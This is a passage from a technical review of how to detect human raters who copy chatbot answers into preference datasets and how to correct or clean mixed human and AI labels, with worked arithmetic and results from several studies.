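| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

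The conditioned method detected GPT-4 copiers far better than the other methods did, and its performance varied less across mixtures. In the least favourable tenth of the mixtures, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while each of the other methods had an AUC of 0.45 or lower. An AUC below 0.5 means that a method rated the cheaters as more trustworthy than the honest workers.

With the four weaker models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better. These models' labels probably differed enough from people's that the copiers looked like outliers, which a consensus-based method can find. The older methods also did well when there were few AI copiers, but became much worse as the number grew.

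Current chatbots are probably more like GPT-4 than like the other four models in how closely they match people, so the first row is the best guide to them, though a rough one because all five models are several generations old. Newer models may be harder to detect if they agree more with people, but easier if they give more consistent answers, since the requester's labels would then match the copiers' more closely.

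The conditioned method's advantage was much smaller on social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. With GPT-4 copiers, its AUC on these three tasks was between 0.85 and 0.94, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for ordinary correlated agreement.

The scores of honest workers and cheaters overlapped in every realistic setting. In one mixture on the preference data, 10% of the labellers copied GPT-4, 5% answered at random and 5% favoured the most common answer. The original workers scored higher on average than any kind of cheater, but some of them scored below the cheaters' average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these workers had themselves cheated and that others had received unusually hard questions. If some had cheated, the true AUC is somewhat higher than the measured one.

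The requester needs model labels for only some of the questions. Labeling half of them was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of task and model, and a fifth could be enough where human and AI labels differed clearly.

If the requester doesn't know which chatbot the raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for each likely model and keeping the lowest. A copier should get at least one low score, while an honest rater's scores should all be high. They tested this with copiers who chose between two models, and it remained the most robust method. With a long list of models, though, more honest raters would get a low score by chance.

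They argue that copying is less of a concern when every cheater uses a different model, because the cheaters' answers are then less correlated and differ more noticeably from the crowd's. The evidence that capable models from different companies make many of the same mistakes weakens this argument.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written judgments, which could suit the justifications that preference raters often have to write. They took reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used GPT-4 to convert each review into 19 scores, such as +1 for praising the novelty of the method or −1 for criticising it. They removed the part of each review's scores that pointed in the same direction as an AI-written review of that paper, and compared the rest with other reviewers' scores. This separated real reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the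 reviews directly. Because the method uses the reviewers' opinions rather than their wording, it might not flag someone who used a chatbot only to polish their English.

### Learning what AI judgments look like

Peer prediction needs several raters per question but no examples of cheating. Li, Tan and colleagues instead trained a classifier, J-Detector, on judgments known to come from people or from AI. J-Detector can assess a rater even if nobody else answered the same questions.

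The inputs are a rater's scores and the responses they judged. J-Detector doesn't use written comments. For each judgment, it combines three kinds of features:

- the scores themselves
- measurements of the responses, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, complexity of sentences and frequency of hedging words like "possibly"
- ratings by another language model, Qwen3-8B, of the responses' style, wording and format, and on the criteria that the judges used

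For a preference pair, the classifier also uses the differences between the two responses, such as how much longer one is. The features let it learn, for example, that AI judges' scores rise more steeply with response length than people's scores do. Qwen's ratings serve a purpose similar to the requester's labels in the conditioned method, because AI judges tend to share biases.

A standard classifier, such as a random forest, uses the features to score how likely each judgment is to come from an AI. J-Detector then adds up the scores for a group of judgments from one rater. If each judgment contributes log-odds of 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% probability of AI, four judgments add up to 1.2 (77%) and sixteen to 4.8 (99%). With real judgments, the total grows less steadily because many scores favor the wrong type of rater.

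The researchers tested J-Detector on four datasets and 20 AI judges, the newest from 2025. The table shows the AUC of J-Detector's random-forest version and of the best adapted text detector for groups of four judgments.

| Dataset | What the judges did | Adapted text detector | J-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Gave a response five scores | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Gave a research paper five scores | 0.995 | 0.997 |
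| ANTIQUE | Rated and ranked three answers to a question | 0.568 | 0.906 |
| HelpSteer3 | Compared two responses | 0.657 | 0.770 |

J-Detector was weakest on HelpSteer3, the dataset closest to ordinary preference labels. It did better with more judgments per rater. On HelpSteer3, its F1 score rose from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for groups of sixteen. F1 combines the share of AI judgments a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Methods no better than guessing scored about 50%.

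Less detailed ratings made detection harder. When Li and colleagues merged HelpSteer3's seven levels into three (first response better, tie, second response better), F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. When they kept only one of the five scores in the NeurIPS reviews, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. A choice between A and B is even less detailed, with one dimension and two levels.

They summarise these effects in a simplified formula:

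detectability = 1 − exp(−β · m · d · ln S · Δ²),

where m is the number of judgments, d the number of scores in each, S the number of possible values, and Δ now stands for the distance between the human and AI distributions of judgments. β is a constant for the dataset and the model. Moving from seven levels to two cuts ln S from 1.95 to 0.69, so a detector would need about 2.8 times as many judgments to compensate. Halving the distance between people and AI would require four times as many. The formula treats every score as separate evidence, which is optimistic when one rater's scores are related.

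AI judgments seem to be getting more like human ones. Judgments by commercial models were generally harder to detect than those by open models, and larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning models and models trained specifically as judges were harder still. Models with higher scores on Arena, which reflect how much people like their answers, were also harder to detect. Raters who use the best available chatbot would therefore be the hardest to catch.

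Detection also gets worse when the judgments come from a mix of AI models. When Li and colleagues trained and tested detectors on mixtures of up to ten models, F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8% to as low as 66.9%. Hired raters can choose their own chatbots, so the lower figure is probably more realistic for a large workforce.

J-Detector also depends on its training examples. The AI examples came from the researchers' own prompts, which asked for a reason and then scores in a fixed format. A rater who asks a chatbot "which is better?" may get different answers. It is also uncertain whether all the judgments labeled human came from people.

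Combining judgments with written comments may be more promising. In a test on paper reviews with only 60 training examples, a text detector scored 67.2%, J-Detector 64.4% and the two combined 74.6%. With more training data but 15% of the review texts missing, the text detector scored 90.5% and the combination 99.3%. A preference project that collects short justifications could try the same combination.

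### Finding copies of the same profile

Recommender systems have faced a similar problem for longer. A seller who wants to promote a film usually needs many fake profiles, and profiles that a program creates in the same way resemble one another more than real users do. Many methods for detecting this kind of manipulation, called shilling, rely on that similarity. Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a summary of a podcast episode, describes finding profiles with unusually high correlations through principal component analysis, which reduces many users' ratings to a few shared patterns.

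In the average attack, a common way to promote a film with fake profiles, each profile gives the promoted film the top score and gives ordinary films their average rating to look normal. Two such profiles agree perfectly on the ordinary films, which is rare between real people.

This method is weak because an attacker can easily vary the fake profiles while still having each one give the promoted film five stars. Suppose the films' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. If the program adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 stars to each of the other ratings, the correlation between two fake profiles falls from 1 to 0.8. With a standard deviation of 1 star, it falls to 0.2, and the profiles could easily pass for those of two real users.

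*A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes "invisible" attacks, whose profiles blend in with real ones to escape detection. It reports that an attack can use just one fake profile. A search for similar profiles would find no match for it. According to Data Skeptic, attackers keep adapting and now use large language models.

Raters who copy a chatbot usually want to save effort, not to promote an item, so most of them have little reason to coordinate or vary their answers. They may still be hard to find by similarity alone, because in a large workforce many pairs of honest raters can agree closely by chance. Suppose two honest raters agree on 70% of questions, and a company investigates any pair that agrees on 90%. With 1,000 honest raters, there are 499,500 pairs. If each pair had 20 questions in common, about 17,700 pairs would reach 90%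 by chance. With 100 questions in common, the expected number falls below one, but few preference projects have nearly that much overlap. Raters with similar tastes would add more false alarms.

A copier who knows about the check can also defeat it easily. If two people copy the same chatbot but each reverses a random fifth of its answers, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), slightly less often than an honest pair does.

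The conditioned method handles these random changes better. Among the questions that the chatbot answered "A", each copier answers "A" 80% of the time, at random. Two copiers' answers therefore match 68% of the time, whether they are answering the same question or different ones, so they still score 0. The random changes make copiers' answers less alike, but don't add any of the judgments that real people share.

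Other checks compare each rater with the consensus, as the helpfulness filter in Community Notes does, and fail once enough bad raters have moved that consensus. Wrongly flagging genuine users is an old problem too. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, noted that many of the profiles flagged by existing detectors were genuine. He proposed two statistical methods that needed no labelled examples, and reported high accuracy for them.

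### How many honest raters a good detector would accuse

Even a good detector can have low precision when cheaters are rare, because a small error rate among many honest people produces a lot of false accusations.

This example assumes a project with 1,000 raters, of whom 100 copy a chatbot, and a detector with an AUC of 0.85, the conditioned method's average when raters copy GPT-4. Because an AUC alone doesn't determine how many people a detector would accuse, the example also assumes that honest and copying raters' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The company accuses raters who score below a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold results in fewer accusations against honest raters but misses more copiers.

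| Honest raters the rule flags | Honest raters accused (of 900) | Copiers caught (of 100) | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 5% | 45 | 43 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 57 | 61% |
| 20% | 180 | 73 | 71% |

With a 5% rule, the company accuses more honest people than copiers. A 1% rule lowers the share of false accusations to nearly a third, but the company then misses four out of five copiers.

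If only 20 of the 1,000 raters copied, the 5% rule would flag 49 honest raters and about 9 copiers, so 85% of the flagged raters would be honest. A better detector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With an AUC of 0.97, the highest in the simulations on preference data, and 100 copiers, the rule would flag 45 honest raters and 84 copiers, so about a third of the flagged raters would still be honest.

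A company can reduce false accusations by using a low score only as a reason for a second check. Suppose the second check identifies 80% of copiers and wrongly flags 10% of honest raters. Of the 45 honest raters and 43 copiers that the 5% rule flagged, about 4 or 5 honest raters and 34 copiers would still be flagged, so only about 12% of the accusations would be false.

A second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An honest person with unusual tastes may fail every test that compares their choices with other people's, so repeating such a test would do little to clear them. Timing records, screenshots or a short supervised session would give more independent evidence.

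A detector too inaccurate to judge individual raters can still help estimate how many of them copy. The 5% rule flags 88 of the 1,000 raters in the main example. If the company knows that the rule flags 5% of honest raters and 43% of copiers, the correction used earlier for AI-written summaries gives (0.088 − 0.05) / (0.43 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the true share. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates, which so far come from simulated cheaters and from workers the researchers assumed were honest. If the rule actually flagged 7% of honest raters, the same 88 flags would give an estimate of only 5%.

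## Cleaning and correcting mixed preference data

If a dataset marks its AI labels, a developer can measure their bias against a small set of human labels and subtract it. This correction is only as good as the human labels, so if a fifth of them are secretly copied from the same AI, a fifth of its bias remains. If the AI labels are unmarked, the developer has to search for harmful labels without knowing whether a human or an AI produced them. This kind of cleaning often improves the trained model, but it can also delete honest minority opinions and raise the share of AI labels in the dataset.

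### Subtracting the bias of marked AI labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with a large set of pairs that only an AI has labelled and a smaller set that people have labelled. The AI labels the human set too, so every pair in it has two labels. The differences between them reveal the AI's bias, which the method subtracts from the loss on the large set:

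corrected loss = average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

Here ℓ is the Bradley–Terry penalty for a label. The method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, but the same formula would work for a separate reward model.

The weight w matters when different models wrote the responses in the two sets. If the model behind the AI-labelled set was twice as likely to write each of the two responses in a human-labelled pair, that pair counts four times (2 × 2). The weights adjust only for the responses, so they can't make up for human labels that cover the wrong prompts or come from the wrong people.

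The expression in brackets is zero when the person and the AI agree. When they disagree, it equals the score of the person's choice minus the score of the AI's choice, so training lowers the loss by increasing that difference.

In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer response A, but the AI rater chooses it only 5% of the time. A developer has 9,000 such pairs labelled only by the AI and 1,000 labelled by both the AI and humans. Using the human label where there is one and the AI label elsewhere gives A 10% of the labels and a score gap of −2.20. But the 1,000 double-labelled pairs show that the AI chooses A 50 percentage points less often than humans do. Adding those 50 points to the 5% in the large set gives 55%, for a gap of +0.20, the same as with purely human labels. The corrected loss gives this result because its slope is σ(d) − q − (p − q), which is zero where σ(d) = p.

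The theory behind DDPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that scores are bounded and that the language model isn't too complex. The last two assumptions matter because the formula doesn't stop a flexible model from memorising the disputed pairs and widening their gaps indefinitely. The theory also assumes that the human labels are genuine and independent of one another. Xia and colleagues list relaxing the independence assumption as future work.

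### When the AI labels are worth keeping

Removing bias doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. The correction relies on differences between AI and human labels, which vary by chance from sample to sample. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, the AI errs equally in both directions and the AI-labelled set is very large. A single human label then has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between the AI and human labels has a variance of ν, the share of pairs on which they disagree.

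If ν is 10%, the corrected estimate from 1,000 human labels is about as precise as an estimate from 2,500 human labels without the AI. If ν is 32%, as it was for Gemini and Arena's visitors, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 780 human labels, so the developer would do better to ignore the AI. As a compromise, the developer can give the AI labels less weight.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found a similar limit when researchers used AI to label text for statistical analyses. Simply combining human and AI labels produced false positives in 30–38% of tests, when the intended rate was 5%. One correction method restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects.

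The human sample also has to cover the kinds of comparisons that the AI rater gets wrong. Suppose an AI rater overrates long answers by 20 points on advice questions and underrates them by 20 on coding questions. With equal numbers of each, its average bias is zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of AI labels on online conversations, found that correcting for measured error rates did not repair this kind of structured bias. It recommends dividing the human sample into strata that match the structure under study. DDPO works pair by pair, so in principle it can learn that the bias differs between advice and coding, but only if people have labelled enough pairs of both kinds.

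### How well the correction worked

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated an AI rater by flipping 40% of human labels at random, then restored the original labels for a random 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, served as the AI rater, and a larger model from the same family stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained models' responses, which were generated with little randomness.

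| Task and source of errors | Before preference training | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, DDPO | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, small AI rater | 48% | 72% | 79% | 84% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between uncorrected and reference labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from an actual model. The 60% figure is the better guide to AI raters because random errors, unlike a model's, follow no consistent pattern. Even that test used no human labels. A larger model stood in for people and also judged the results.

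The experiments also don't compare DDPO with the most obvious alternative, a model trained only on the restored 20% of labels. By the arithmetic above, adding AI labels with 40% random errors would make an estimated percentage less precise than using the human labels alone. Training a language model is more complicated than estimating a percentage, but without this comparison it's unclear how much the AI labels contributed.

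A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), estimates preference probabilities without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It is slower because it has to generate new responses during training. In a test where one AI model stood in for people and another was the biased rater, DIPO raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%. A version that gave more weight to the stand-in's labels reached 82.4%, compared with 84.3% when all the labels were reference labels.

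In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a similar correction for image generators, using vision-language models as raters. They report results that matched and sometimes exceeded training on human labels alone, though the quality of pictures may be easier or harder for an AI to judge than the quality of answers.

### AI labels in the human set

The correction treats the human set as ground truth. If some of the labels in that set were copied from the same AI rater, the correction gives the same result as a very large human set with the same share of AI labels. The table continues the 55% example.

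| Copied labels in the "human" set | Measured AI bias | Corrected share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −50 points | 55% | +0.20 |
| 10% | −45 points | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −40 points | 45% | −0.20 |
| 50% | −25 points | 30% | −0.85 |

The ranking flips just above 10%, the same threshold as in a dataset with no correction. The 9,000 marked AI labels neither worsen the bias nor reveal it.

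A result by Pham and colleagues explains why copied labels are so hard to notice. Their version of the method multiplies each difference between a human label and the AI's by the total number of pairs divided by the number of human-labelled pairs. With 1,000 human labels among 10,000 pairs, the multiplier is 10. A copied label matches the AI's and so adds nothing to the correction, but a person's careless click counts ten times if it differs from the AI's choice. Copying also makes the AI rater look more accurate, as in the earlier example of an AI judge, so the developer may conclude that fewer human labels are needed.

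*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers an alternative for researchers who have no trusted human labels. The method combines several imperfect measurements but requires stronger assumptions about the AI's errors. Capable models often make the same mistakes, so a developer would have to test those assumptions before using several chatbots as the measurements.

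### Tracing harm to individual labels

When AI labels are unmarked, a developer can ask which labels make the reward model worse. Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on a trusted validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's penalty).

A gradient measures how a loss would change with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data would rise as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful by that standard.

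Suppose a reward model has one parameter, the points it adds for each extra 100 words, and one response in every pair is 100 words longer than the other. Half of the training labels favour the longer response, so the fitted value is zero. If people preferred the shorter response in every validation pair, the gradient of the validation loss is +0.5 and H is 0.25. A training label that favours the longer response has a gradient of −0.5, so its influence is −0.5 × 4 × −0.5 = +1. A label that favours the shorter one has an influence of −1. All labels for the longer response get the same +1, including those from people who read both responses and found the longer one better.

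Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. To imitate raters who favour length, they took a fifth of the labels and made each one favour the longer response. Many already did, so this flipped 6.56% of all labels. The setup is close to the longer-answer program from the first section, with an AI share of 20%. For sycophancy, they had two language models rate how much each response flattered or agreed with the user. They then flipped 4.17% of labels, in pairs where the preferred response was slightly less sycophantic.

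The trusted set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which they preferred the less sycophantic response. The table shows the AUC for finding the flipped labels.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
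| Distance from the trusted set (Mahalanobis) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which compared the helpfulness of the responses directly. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions found 5 percentage points more of the length flips and 15 points more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o did.

Even so, most of the labels the method flagged had not been flipped. To find 80% of the length flips, it also had to flag 34% of the other labels. In a set of 15,000, that means catching about 790 flipped labels and flagging 4,700 others, some of which may have been wrong before the experiment. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original data and had people review the 100 most suspicious labels, the reviewers considered 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. They considered 13 of 100 random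 labels wrong.

Fifty trusted pairs were enough to detect the flips accurately, but they had to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from HelpSteer2, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. The trusted set also determines what counts as harm. When the researchers reversed the most suspicious 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where people preferred the shorter response, but fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where they preferred the longer one.

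Even the reward model trained on unaltered labels was right only 49% of the time when the two groups are weighted by size, which is no better than guessing. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that influence functions can find planted labeling errors, but weak evidence that reversing those labels produces a good reward model.

Labels copied from an undeclared chatbot with many subtle preferences would be harder to target than labels that follow a rule about length. A developer would need a trusted set that exposes each preference. If that set also contained labels copied from the chatbot, they would make honest disagreement with the chatbot look harmful.

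### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark comparing 13 methods of cleaning preference data. Two methods used GPT-4o to find doubtful labels, six used reward models, and five used rules of thumb based on features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained a language model (Llama 3 8B) on the results, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

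In the table, "six-model majority" means that more than half of six public reward models preferred the rejected response. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF (human labels) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | PKU-SafeRLHF (human and AI labels) | HelpSteer2 (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six-model majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
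| Six-model majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Methods that beat no cleaning | 8 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Removing pairs by a majority vote of six models was the only method that improved the score on all four datasets. It also helped in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. It was less reliable with other language models and sometimes lowered their scores on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

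Five of the methods came in two versions, one that removed doubtful pairs and one that flipped their labels. Removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, which flipping the label can't fix. Examples included a bare greeting and a request to describe products without any information about them.

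This explanation makes the result less relevant to copied labels, because a rater may well consult a chatbot about a good prompt. Flipping can also work if the filter relies on better evidence. In the curation project described earlier, Liu and colleagues filtered labels with two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels that this filter kept and 92% of those it flipped. With an older reward model alone, the figures were 72% and 61%.

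PrefCleanBench can't measure how many of the flagged labels were wrong, because the correct labels are unknown. Its evaluation also relies on AI, using the reward model's scores and GPT-4o's comparisons of the models' answers on 200 prompts, with a human check on only 50. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement circular validation and warns that it can create a false sense of accuracy.

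Two of the datasets contain AI labels, but Yeh and Li did not add AI labels to human data at a known rate or check whether the methods removed AI labels. Min and colleagues introduced regular biases without using an AI rater's preferences. The Arena experiment described earlier is the closest test of correction because its mixture contained labels from a real AI rater, Gemini, but it did not test whether those labels could be found among the human ones.

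### How cleaning can raise the AI share

Most of these methods treat disagreement with a model or a majority as a sign of error, but in preference data it may just reflect a different opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. *CleanRM* (2026) distinguishes pairs where one response breaks an explicit instruction, which makes the other clearly better, from pairs that trade practical help against empathy, where either choice is reasonable.

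Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a detailed answer and one-third prefer a brief one. The correct score gap between the two answers is 0.69. If the developer deletes every label that conflicts with the majority, the remaining labels are unanimous and the gap can grow until training stops. Anyone who later checked the cleaned dataset would find no sign of the minority's preference. Yeh and Li caution that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

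AI labels are more likely to survive this filter, because a chatbot tends to agree with other models. If AI labels pass with probability a and human labels with probability h, the AI share after filtering is

ε′ = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)h).

If AI raters produce 20% of the labels, and the filter agrees with 95% of those (a = 0.95) and 70% of the human labels (h = 0.70), removing the labels it disagrees with raises the AI share to 25%. Flipping them instead is worse, because each flipped label becomes the filter's judgment. Out of 1,000 labels, 200 come from AI raters and the filter flips 240 of the 800 human ones, so AI decides 440.

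Figures from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* suggest that this could happen with real data. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF's 321,600 human labels but only 6% of UltraFeedback's 97,816 AI labels. If a developer combined the two datasets and deleted the flagged labels, 95% of the deleted labels would be human and the AI share would rise from 23% to 32%. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of the human labels in HelpSteer, so the rate isn't always this high, and many of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF are probably real mistakes. But a developer who counted only the remaining flags would think the combined dataset reflected human preferences better, even though a smaller share of its labels came from humans.

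A simple safeguard is to show people a random sample of the deleted pairs without telling them the original label or the filter's choice. If they often agree with the deleted labels, the filter is removing opinions as well as mistakes. The developer can also compare deletion rates between groups of raters, keep pairs on which people are genuinely divided, and record how divided they are.

### Records that make correction possible

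Most of this requires information recorded during labelling, but public preference datasets often provide little more than the prompt, two responses and a choice. The table lists records that would help.

| Record | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A stable, pseudonymous identity for each rater | Compare raters, remove one rater's labels, check whether cleaning affects some groups more |
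| Label source: person alone, person with AI help, or AI | Estimate the bias of each source and weight it separately |
| AI model, version, instructions and order of responses | Have the same AI rater label the human set |
| The AI's probability for each response | Distinguish a confident choice from a near tie |
| Every individual vote, before any majority decision | Preserve divided opinions |
| How the developer selected pairs for human labelling | Weight the human sample to represent the whole dataset |
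| Original labels, with the reason for each deletion or change | Undo a mistaken cleaning step |

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping an AI's full probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can affect how efficiently human labels correct the results. Keeping the probabilities requires almost no extra resources.

The label source is the least reliable of these records, because someone who secretly copies a chatbot will report having worked alone. The developer therefore also needs verified labels from people who work under supervision without access to a chatbot. These people shouldn't see the AI's choice before making their own, since *Modernizing Ground Truth* cites evidence that AI suggestions make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. If the AI and human labels disagree on 30% of pairs, measuring the AI's average bias to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly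 460 verified labels. Each type of prompt the developer wants to check separately requires roughly another 460.

A verified sample could also help with unmarked labels. The developer could treat the whole dataset as one imperfect rater, collect verified labels for a random sample of its pairs, and apply the same correction without identifying who copied. Xia and colleagues did not test this use. It would probably add little precision, because even honest people often label the same pair differently, but a large difference between the recorded and verified labels would show that the dataset was biased and on which kinds of prompt.
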